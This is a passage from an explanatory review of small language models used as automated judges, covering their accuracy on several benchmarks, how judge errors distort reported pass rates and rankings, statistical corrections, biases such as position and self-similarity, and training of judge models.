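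Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores on HellaSwag to the common sense it demands. That is a little odd, because the judge was given the correct option and only had to check whether the response chose it. The strongest judges' scores are also suspiciously close. Phi-4, its two larger reasoning versions and the Qwen3 models from 4B up, when allowed to reason, all score between 79.2% and 79.7%. Wrong labels would produce a ceiling like this, because every competent judge would appear to fail on the responses whose chosen option the program had misread. The paper acknowledges that the program can mislabel some mathematical answers, but doesn't raise the possibility for multiple-choice questions. If mislabelling is the cause, good judges with an answer key are more than 90% accurate.

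When the top three judges gave quick verdicts, 60–65% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted. Fewer than a third of the responses were wrong, so if Phi-4's errors followed the same pattern, it accepted about one wrong answer in five and rejected about one right answer in 17.

### The same kind of task without the answer

Laddha and colleagues did not test judging without a reference, which they describe as harder. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested it with many of the same models. The judges saw a question and an answer from GPT-4o mini, and had to decide whether the answer was right. About half the answers to the MATH questions were wrong, so a judge that approved every answer would score about 50%.

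The table compares the two studies. The figures without the answer are averages over three branches of mathematics.

| Judge | Accuracy on MATH, answer supplied | Accuracy on MATH, no answer | Wrong answers caught, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.5 | 54.1 | 6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.7 | 57.8 | 14% |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.8 | 70.8 | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.0 | 62.4 | 24% |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.1 | 69.1 | 41% |
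| Qwen3 32B | not tested | 84.6 | 69% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because different models wrote the answers and the share of correct answers differed. Comparing each score with a baseline that approves every answer accounts for the second difference. Qwen3 14B avoided 84% of the baseline's errors when it had a reference answer, but only 38% when it didn't. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a reference greatly helped Qwen3-32B on a similar task.

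A judge with a reference answer has to compare two answers, but without one it has to solve the problem itself or find the mistake in someone else's solution. Bi and colleagues found that models which solve more problems also tend to judge better. A weak judge that can't tell whether an answer is right usually approves it. Qwen3 8B, for example, accepted nearly every right answer and about three-quarters of the wrong ones.

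Larger models tend to judge mathematics better, but the gains are uneven. Qwen3 8B did worse than 4B, and the 32B model is an outlier that judges far better than expected from its problem-solving scores. Gemma 3 improved more steadily, with average accuracy of 71% at 4B, 74% at 12B and 77% at 27B. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54% and the much larger Llama 3 70B only 65%, so an older model can be a poor judge of mathematics at almost any size.

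Bi and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge show how easily overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to catch wrong answers. Gemma 3 4B scored 81% but caught only 7% of the wrong answers. For both figures to hold, about four in five of the answers must have been right, so approving every answer would have scored roughly the same. Qwen3 14B scored only six points higher, at 87%, but caught 54% of the wrong answers.

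### Judging whether a response followed its instructions

Many responses can't be checked against a single correct answer. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Some were single requests, some came late in a conversation, and some involved a system prompt. One of 16 models wrote all eight responses to each instruction, so differences in style between models didn't affect the comparison. Human annotators marked whether each response met each constraint, except where the instruction came with a program that could check the constraint.

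Wen and colleagues used these labels to build a preference graph for each instruction. It links two responses only if one meets every constraint that the other meets, plus at least one more. Suppose response A meets all three constraints in a prompt, B meets the first two and C meets only the third. A is better than both B and C. But B and C have no link, because each meets a constraint that the other breaks, and the labels don't indicate which constraint matters more. Annotators reviewed every link and kept 71.2%, discarding those they found ambiguous. The finished benchmark has 6,011 responses and 9,145 links.

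In the main test, the judge received a checklist of the constraints and gave a yes/no verdict on each. The response's score was the share of "yes" verdicts. The table shows F1 for passes, F1 for violations, and Kendall's tau-b between the judge's ranking and the graph.

| Judge | F1 for passes | F1 for violations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
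| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The first column of scores makes small judges look nearly as good as people. But 74.6% of the constraints were met, so a judge that passed everything would have a precision of 74.6% and perfect recall, which gives an F1 for passes of

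2 × 0.746 / (1 + 0.746) = 0.85.

Qwen3 8B only equals that score, and Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B fall below it.

On violations, the same kind of calculation for a judge that marks everything as a violation gives 0.41, which is higher than the score of any of the six open judges in the table. Both baselines are approximate, because Wen and colleagues calculate F1 for each example and then average. The open judges' rankings are still better than chance, but these judges very rarely report a violation. If we treat the two F1 scores as though they covered all the verdicts at once, they imply that Qwen3 8B caught about one violation in five, Gemini 3 Pro about three in five, and people about two in three.

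Larger judges do better within each family, but a newer generation can help more than extra size. Qwen3 8B beats Qwen2.5 72B on all three measures, perhaps partly because the Qwen3 models can think before answering. The open models still score far below Gemini, whatever their size or generation. Moving from Qwen3 8B to 32B raises violation F1 by 0.05, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.34 higher than Qwen3 32B.

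The test may be slightly unfair to the weaker judges because each judge assessed the whole checklist in one reply, which tends to lower accuracy. This could account for some of the missed violations, but the known effect is too small to explain the gap.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

The studies' different measures do not seem to fully explain the gap between their results. When most responses are good, a judge can miss many violations and still have high accuracy, but its violation F1 will be low. However, Qwen3 8B was tested in both studies, and its results differ widely even when both are expressed as F1. In Laddha and colleagues' test, 11% of its quick verdicts were wrong. If 60–65% of those errors were wrong answers that it accepted, its F1 for spotting wrong answers was about 0.82. On IF-RewardBench, its F1 for spotting violations was 0.28.

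The two tests also disagree when F1 is converted to accuracy. Qwen3 8B's two F1 scores on IF-RewardBench correspond to an accuracy of roughly 75%, almost exactly what a judge would get by passing everything. In Laddha and colleagues' test, the model scored about 20 points higher than such a judge.

The remaining explanation is the task, and the MATH comparison suggests that the lack of a reference answer accounts for a large part of the difference. Laddha and colleagues asked the judge whether a final answer matched the one in the prompt. Wen and colleagues asked the judge to find errors anywhere in a response, without a correct answer for comparison. The judge might have to count words, detect that one paragraph lacks a required phrase or decide whether the tone suits the audience. A checklist specifies what to look for but not what a correct response would contain.

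Both studies can therefore be right, because small judges are almost as good as large ones at checking answers against a key, but not at finding faults without one.

### Which conditions make judging harder?

Wen and colleagues also gave judges the responses in pairs without a checklist, asked which one followed the instruction better, and turned the results into a ranking.

| Judge | Rank correlation with checklist | Rank correlation without checklist |
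|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The open judges lost more than half of their already weak correlation, while Gemini 3 Flash lost about a tenth. Wen and colleagues think judges struggle to pick the constraints out of a complex instruction. A checklist lists the constraints for them, so it matters most for the judges that are worst at finding them.

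The checklist also removes much of the difficulty of system prompts. It raised the correlation for Qwen3 32B's rankings from 0.04 to 0.35 when the instruction involved a system prompt, and from 0.19 to 0.24 when it was a single request. Rankings got worse once conversations reached about four turns, and as the number of constraints grew.

Some of the worst results came from a group of instructions in which the system prompt often conflicted with the user's request and should have taken priority. Without a checklist, Qwen3 32B's correlation on this group was −0.45, meaning it tended to prefer the response that obeyed the wrong instruction. The weakness isn't limited to small models, since DeepSeek V3.2, one of the largest open models in the study, scored −0.47.

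Judges did best on objective constraints such as numbers and formatting, which have fairly explicit standards. They did worst on subjective ones, such as style and whether a response suits a situation, and the gap between judges and people was also widest there. This is a problem for anyone who uses a judge to check what a program can't, because those are the constraints on which the judge is weakest. Judges also had more trouble with instructions that set out a sequence of steps or depended on a condition than with plain lists of requirements.

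Rankings were less accurate when stronger models had written the responses. Wen and colleagues suggest that such responses are better and more alike, so the differences between them are harder to find. Laddha and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges tended to be more accurate on the stronger model's answers, by less than one point for the best judges and by five to eight points for the weakest. They argue that correct solutions are easier to verify, but the gain could also arise because more of the stronger model's answers were correct. A judge that approved everything would score 78% on the stronger model's answers and 58% on the weaker one's, so a weak judge that approves too readily will seem more accurate on the stronger model's answers.

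To test how these weaknesses affect results in practice, Wen and colleagues generated eight responses to each of 300 new instructions and had each judge pick the best, using a checklist. The responses that Gemini 3 Flash picked met 85.1% of their constraints on average, compared with 80.8% for Qwen3 8B, 80.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and 80.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. The small judges' picks therefore scored about four points lower than Gemini's, but about the same as those of an open judge roughly ten times their size. The comparison doesn't include random picks, so it doesn't show whether any of the open judges did better than chance.

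### Why did the best judge of correctness fall to ninth?

Laddha and colleagues also had their 16 judges give scores from one to five. They compared the judges' scores for 1,600 summaries of news articles with existing ratings by human experts, and the scores for MT-Bench conversations with those from two large open models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3.5 397B. The table gives Spearman's rho for both comparisons.

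| Judge | Summaries, agreement with people | Conversations, agreement with large models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.052 | −0.034 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.219 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.487 | 0.550 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) | 0.479 | 0.570 |

Phi-4 was the most accurate judge of correctness but ranked ninth on the conversations. Phi-4-Reasoning, which comes from the same base model but always reasons at length before answering, ranked first. Laddha and colleagues hypothesize that checking an answer and scoring overall quality are different skills, and that long reasoning helps with the second.

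The summaries make that explanation less convincing. They are also open-ended, but on them Phi-4 agreed with people more closely than any other judge, and its reasoning version did slightly worse. The two tasks differ in several other ways, including the source of the reference scores. Phi-4-Reasoning may have done well on the conversations partly because it scores them the way large reasoning models do, whether or not people would agree. Human scores for the same conversations would show whether this is so. The ranking is also uncertain, since it is based on 80 conversations and Phi-4 missed eighth place by 0.001.

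As judges get larger, they keep getting better at scoring quality after their accuracy at checking answers has levelled off. Between 4B and 14B, Qwen3's agreement with the large models rose from 0.43 to 0.55, while its accuracy at judging correctness barely changed. On the summaries, the top judges were best at scoring coherence and worst at scoring fluency, so a small judge that can follow an argument may still be poor at noticing clumsy prose.

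### Preferences and hard pairs

Judges often have to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on 11,765 pairs of responses, where guessing would score 50%. About three-quarters of the pairs had labels based on human or AI preferences.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8 |
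| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 69.1 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | 72.7 |

The 9B judge scored six points below the best judge, which has about 300 times as many parameters. Scores fall in a narrow range partly because the labels are matters of taste, which no judge can predict perfectly. Judges below 4B have a more basic problem, which is that the order of the responses affects their choices. When Cao and colleagues asked the 0.8B and 2B judges to compare responses on single qualities such as clarity, both chose whichever response came second about 80% of the time.

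Judges of all sizes often disagreed about correctness. When two judges preferred different responses, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which was more harmful, but only 66% of the time about which had the more correct final answer.

JudgeBench (2024) was designed to test this with pairs of responses to hard questions, where one response is objectively right. GPT-4o did little better than guessing on it. On most RewardBench 2 (2025) questions, a judge must find the one good response among four, so guessing scores about 25%. *EvoLM* (2026) gives scores on both benchmarks for six sizes of Qwen3, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds two more Qwen models, shown in the last two rows of the table.

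| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 2, mathematics | RewardBench 2, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.3 | 22.1 | 29.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.3 | 61.6 | 77.6 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 | 59.5 | 73.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 65.3 | 67.6 | 81.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 63.7 | 66.5 | 83.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.5 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 43.1 |
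| Qwen3.6 27B | 84.0 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 45.6 |

The two sets of rows used different prompts, so small differences between them mean little. In *EvoLM*, the judge scored each response separately, using a rubric from a second model trained to write rubrics for that judge. A judge that gives both responses in a pair the same score can't pick the right one, which probably explains why the smallest models scored below 50% on JudgeBench.

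Among the Qwen3 judges in *EvoLM*, the 14B model scores highest on both benchmarks. The newer Qwen3.6 27B scores 84% on JudgeBench, much higher than the 14B model, and also beats a 235B model from the previous generation. On hard pairs, a 14B judge is therefore well behind current models twice its size, although the different prompts may explain some of the gap.

Instruction following is the exception, with accuracy rising by only 24 points from 0.6B to 14B, compared with 53 points on mathematics. Even Qwen3.6 27B gets fewer than half of the instruction-following items right. When Wen and colleagues ran the same part of RewardBench 2, Qwen3 8B scored 40%, Qwen3 32B 38% and Gemini 3 Flash 79%.

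## How do a judge's errors distort the scores it reports?

A judge that misses bad responses usually makes models look better than they are and the differences between them look smaller. If the judge's error rates have been measured and are the same for every model, a short formula can correct both effects. If the rates differ between models, the judge can rank a worse model above a better one, and testing on more items won't fix this.

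### Why can a repeatable judge be wrong?

Random errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so they tend to cancel out in an average. Grading four times as many responses halves their effect on the average. Systematic errors push scores in one direction, and grading more responses does not remove them. Grading the same response twice reveals only the random errors.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges on 300 responses. Each judge scored every response three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same responses.

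| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over people's scores | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more repeatable judge but the less accurate one. Its scores were 23 points too high, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Judging four times as many responses would roughly halve that margin but would not correct the excess. The judges' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with people's scores, so two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

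A 124M version of GPT-2 wrote all the responses, so they were far worse than what judges usually grade today. The nine people also agreed unusually closely for ratings of this kind, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of raters, and the paper doesn't explain why. The exact figures may differ in other settings, but they show that a judge can be both highly repeatable and inaccurate.

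DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, their study of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They tuned two 8B models, Granite 4.1 and Qwen3, to give students feedback, and had five judges grade the responses to 200 scenarios on seven criteria. Three judges were open models of 27B to 31B, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The open judges ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, so they were almost bound to give the same scores when rerun. When one of them failed to return a score, it failed again on a rerun.

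The choice of judge affected the scores much more than the choice of coach. On correctness, the Granite coach scored 0.73 when GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge and 0.95 when Granite 4.2 30B was, while the two coaches' scores never differed by more than 0.036 under the same judge. Differences between scores from different judges would therefore mostly reflect how strict the judges are. No dental expert has graded the responses, so nobody knows which judge's scores are most accurate.

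Developers can correct for strictness if they have trustworthy scores to compare against. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained a small model to predict preference scores from the scores of ten judges, each grading a different quality. When they made the judges artificially harsh or generous, the trained model's predictions stayed fairly accurate, while a simple average of the judges' scores became much less accurate.

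Errors in the training scores did more damage, and the effect again depended on whether they were random. The trained model normally explained about 58% of the variation in preferences. It still explained over 50% when 30% of the simulated raters gave randomly noisy scores, but less than 40% when half of the raters had a systematic bias or avoided extreme scores. A large language model simulated all the preferences, so the experiment shows how the method responds to errors but not how well it predicts real people's scores.

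### How do errors change a pass rate?

When a judge gives only passes and fails, even random mistakes distort the pass rate. Failing a good response lowers the rate and passing a bad one raises it, so the mistakes cancel out only if both kinds are equally common.

Let θ be the share of a model's responses that are truly good, s the chance that the judge passes a good response, and c the chance that it fails a bad one. A response can be good and pass, which happens with probability θs, or be bad and pass by mistake, which happens with probability (1 − θ)(1 − c). The reported pass rate is the sum:

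p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c).

Rearranging gives

p = (1 − c) + θ(s + c − 1).

The first term, 1 − c, is what the judge would report for a model whose responses were all bad. It is the same for every model, so it cancels out when we compare two of them:

p_B − p_A = (s + c − 1)(θ_B − θ_A).

The judge therefore multiplies the true gap by s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes everything.

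Suppose 70% of model A's responses and 80% of model B's are good. A small and a large judge both pass 95% of good responses, but the small one catches 40% of the bad ones and the large one catches 80%. Some small judges catch even fewer, such as Qwen3 8B, which caught only about one violation in five on IF-RewardBench.

| | True rate | Small judge reports | Large judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|
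| Model A | 70% | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| Gap | 10 points | 3.5 points | 7.5 points |

For model A, the small judge passes 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5% correctly and 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% by mistake. The large judge gets model B's score exactly right, but only by coincidence. Wrong passes and wrong fails balance when

θ = (1 − c) / [(1 − c) + (1 − s)],

which is 80% for the large judge and 92% for the small one. Each judge overstates pass rates below that point and understates those above it.

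A smaller gap takes more items to detect. For a difference to count as significant at the usual 95% level, it must be at least 1.96 times its standard error. If the two models' items are independent, the number needed per model is

n = 1.96² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)².

That comes to about 740 items with the small judge, 245 with the large one and 142 with a perfect one. These sample sizes give only about a 50% chance of detecting the gap, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. An 80% chance requires roughly twice as many items, about 1,520 with the small judge and 500 with the large one.

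### Can the errors be corrected?

Solving the first equation for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

For model A and the small judge, the formula gives (0.845 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35, or 70%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

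The correction doesn't reduce the number of items needed. Dividing by 0.35 stretches the 3.5-point gap back to ten points, but it stretches the random error by the same amount. In practice, s and c must also come from a sample of responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²,

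where n is the number of responses graded only by the judge, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good responses in the labelled sample.

Suppose people label 200 of model B's responses and find 160 good and 40 bad, and the judge then grades so many other responses that the first term is close to zero. The corrected rate has a margin of error of about 11.6 points with the small judge and 4.9 with the large one. Using the 200 labels alone gives a margin of 5.5 points. With this method, the large judge improves slightly on the labels alone, but the small judge gives a worse estimate than they do.

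Lee and colleagues show that when s and c are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than the labels alone. They then estimated both rates for seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, using people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. None of the judges was accurate enough to improve on the votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result also depends on the task.

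Lee and colleagues also tested whether the correction improves rankings. They used people's votes on six models from 2023 and set aside 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The table shows how often all six models were ranked in the right order.

| Judge | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
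| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes set aside | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's ranking was usually right already, so correcting it with error rates estimated from few votes mainly added noise. With more votes, the correction helped.

The order could change only because each model had its own estimates of s and c. If all the models share the same values, the formula is a straight line, so the correction can restore the size of the gaps between models but leaves their ranking unchanged, even if it's wrong.

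The method also works for grades. Instead of s and c, it uses the chance that the judge reports each grade, given the true grade. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, 250 of 1,000 papers deserved a "weak accept". A judge that overused the middle grades gave it to 312, and the correction reduced the count to 265. Using more grades requires more labels because there are more error rates to estimate.

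### What if the judge treats models differently?

Both the correction and the item counts in the example assume that the judge has the same error rates for both models. If the small judge instead catches 40% of model B's bad responses but only 20% of model A's, it reports 90.5% for A and 88% for B, so the worse model comes out ahead. Applying the correction with c = 0.40 for both changes these figures to 87% and 80%, which widens A's false lead. Adding more items would not fix the order and would make it look more certain.

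This kind of inconsistency distorts a comparison more easily when the judge is small. The small judge's c for model A only has to fall from 40% to 28% to erase B's lead, whereas the large judge's would have to fall from 80% to 55%.

Position bias, which was strong in the smallest judges that Cao and colleagues tested, can distort the scores from pairwise judging. A simplified example is a judge that automatically picks the second response in half of its comparisons and picks the better response in the other half. If model B is better in 60% of pairs, it will win 80% of them when it always comes second and 30% when it always comes first. Putting B in each position equally often gives it a 55% win rate, so the better model still wins, but its lead over 50% is half what it should be.

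Length bias is harder to remove, because some models write more than others. If a judge is more lenient towards long responses, its c will be lower for the wordier model. Padding the worse response changed some of the verdicts of Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge. In Tiwari's experiment, adjusting for length moved the judges' correlations with people by less than 0.03, but the responses averaged only 130 characters, so this was a weak test of how judges treat long ones.

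Judges also favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges from 7B to 72B and 39 other models. They gave the models 8,707 hard questions from MMLU-Pro, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

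Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the similarity measure corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. The expected agreement assumes that the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on half of a set of ten-option questions, they should agree 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 9 = 28% of the time. If they actually agree 50% of the time, their similarity is (0.50 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or 0.31. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also captures near-agreement.

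All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. The table shows the correlation that remains after adjusting for the judged model's accuracy.

| Judge | Correlation between similarity and score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 |
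| Gemma 2 27B | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 |

The link was generally stronger for small judges, although Gemma 2 27B was no better than the 9B version. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on multiple-choice accuracy, and some models may be relatively better at free-text answers. The results still make sense, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own idea of the answer and will tend to pass mistakes it would have made itself.

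A judge's errors can reverse a ranking. As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's free-text answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% versus 41%). If those accuracies also held for free-text answers and the judge passed 95% of right answers from both models, it caught about 46% of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers and 62% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

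DeShong and colleagues looked for a similar bias and found that no judge clearly favoured the coach from its own family when compared with Gemma 4 31B, which was related to neither coach. But with only 200 responses per coach, the study could easily have missed a small bias.

GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 39% of the Qwen coach's responses and 21.5% of the Granite coach's, a gap of 17.5 points, while the other four judges put the gap between 1 and 3.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only judge to flag 39 of the responses, 29 of which came from the Qwen coach. Without those 39 flags, its gap would have been eight points. If the flags were false alarms, its scores were biased against the Qwen coach. If they were correct, the other judges missed many more invented claims from the Qwen coach than from the Granite coach. Only expert grading could determine whether the flags were correct.

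One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each model, or for groups such as short and long responses, before combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs. But each group needs its own labels, and bad responses can be scarce. A random sample of 200 responses from model B would contain only about 40 bad ones for estimating c.

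### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that using a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The proof applies to pass/fail scores when the labelled responses are a random sample. This limit is especially relevant to small judges, which often grade models more capable than themselves.

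The proof concerns methods that combine many judge verdicts with a few human labels and give estimates that are right on average. A leading example, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score on a large set of responses and adds the average difference (human score minus judge score) on a small labelled set. With the best weight, a weighted average of this estimate and one based on the labels alone is at least as precise as the labels-only estimate.

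The most that any such method can multiply the value of the labels is

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. When the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the judged model's responses, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed two. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. Per 100 responses, the judge makes ten mistakes, as many as the failures it is supposed to count. Even if it catches all ten failures, it must also fail ten good responses. In that case ρ² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8.

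In the earlier example, the small judge multiplies the value of model B's labels by at most 1.2 and the large one by 2.3. The large judge's multiplier can exceed two because its verdicts are 92% accurate, while only 80% of B's responses are good. With the small judge, 200 labels are worth about as much as 246 without a judge. Rogan and Gladen's formula made the estimate worse. Prediction-powered inference does better because it also uses the share of good responses in the labelled sample.

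This extra precision depends on the labelled sample having the same mix of good and bad responses as the test set. When Lee and colleagues simulated samples with a different mix, prediction-powered inference gave biased results but the older formula did not, because it only requires s and c to stay the same. The older formula is therefore safer when people labelled the sample for a different model or at an earlier time.

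In experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues used large models' answers to MMLU questions in place of the official key. The savings factor stayed below two except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using the probability Llama 3.1 405B gave each answer, instead of a right-or-wrong verdict, raised the factor somewhat, but not above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged models of similar or greater ability.

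A judge that often agrees with people may not greatly reduce the number of human labels needed, or even rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge is right a share r of the time, a model's score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, the judge would need to be right more than 99% of the time to correctly rank two models that are two percentage points apart.

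They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. Each question has two possible answers, and several models are right wherever the judge is right. These models can differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where the judge marks right answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, provided the answers for MMLU, the order of the ten leading models changed considerably.

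The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it is when the prompt includes a correct answer. It is also less strict when the judge makes fewer errors than the model it judges. If the judge makes half as many errors, for example, the highest possible factor is four.

### Which verdicts can be trusted?

Users can't tell from an average error rate which verdicts are wrong. Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that majority votes were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. They developed a risk score, SCUR, for finding these items without human labels.

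SCUR combines three warning signs. The first is whether the panel is close to evenly split or unsure. The second is whether each judge's confidence fits what the other judges' verdicts would predict. The third, used where the data allow it, is how much the verdicts change when the answers swap places or the rubric changes. Each sign becomes a percentile, z, relative to other unlabelled items, and the risk score is

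1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

Percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a simple average, so one strong warning sign counts for more.

| Benchmark | Judges | Errors, all items | Errors, least risky half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented claims) | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
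| LLMBar (instruction following) | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (general responses) | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% |

SCUR worked best on MMLU, but almost a quarter of the verdicts it rated safest on LLMBar were wrong. Its advantage over simpler measures of uncertainty was sometimes tiny. On HaluEval, the best simpler measure had an error rate of 8.1% in the half of verdicts it rated least risky. A mistake that all the judges make confidently will also be hard to detect with a score built from their own behaviour.

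Some apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion, especially on Chatbot Arena. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that grading criteria often have several valid interpretations. Items graded on such criteria have no single true label, so s and c depend on whose interpretation counts as correct.

Dropping the risky items could introduce a new bias. Dorner and colleagues warn of this bias when a judge can abstain, because it may abstain more often on responses from better or worse models. Having people grade the risky items instead keeps every response in the comparison.

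## Can training make up for a small judge's size?

Training can make a small judge as accurate as much larger models on tasks that resemble its training data, but much of the gain usually disappears when the dataset, the criteria or the scoring format changes. Judges trained on many criteria adapt better, though they too tend to do best on their own developers' benchmarks.

### Imitating a larger judge

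Developers trained many early open judges to copy the verdicts of a large proprietary model. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Developers collect instructions, responses from several models, and verdicts from GPT-4 or people. They choose a prompt template that asks for either the better of two responses or a score for one. They then use ordinary instruction tuning to train an open model to reproduce the verdict, sometimes with an explanation.

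JudgeLM (2023) is a version of Vicuna tuned on GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of responses. The first Prometheus (2023) scores single responses against written criteria, and GPT-4 generated all of its training data. On test sets built like their training sets, JudgeLM-7B matched 82.4% of the labels, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4, and Prometheus-13B's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the labels, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's scores. But GPT-4 had also produced the labels, so these results show that a small model can copy GPT-4's verdicts, not that it judges as well as a person would.

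Prometheus 2 (2024) can both score single responses and compare pairs. Its developers tuned one copy of a model for each task, then merged the two sets of parameters. It still did worse than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B on most of Biskupski and Kleber's datasets, which used custom criteria.

### Training a model to output a score

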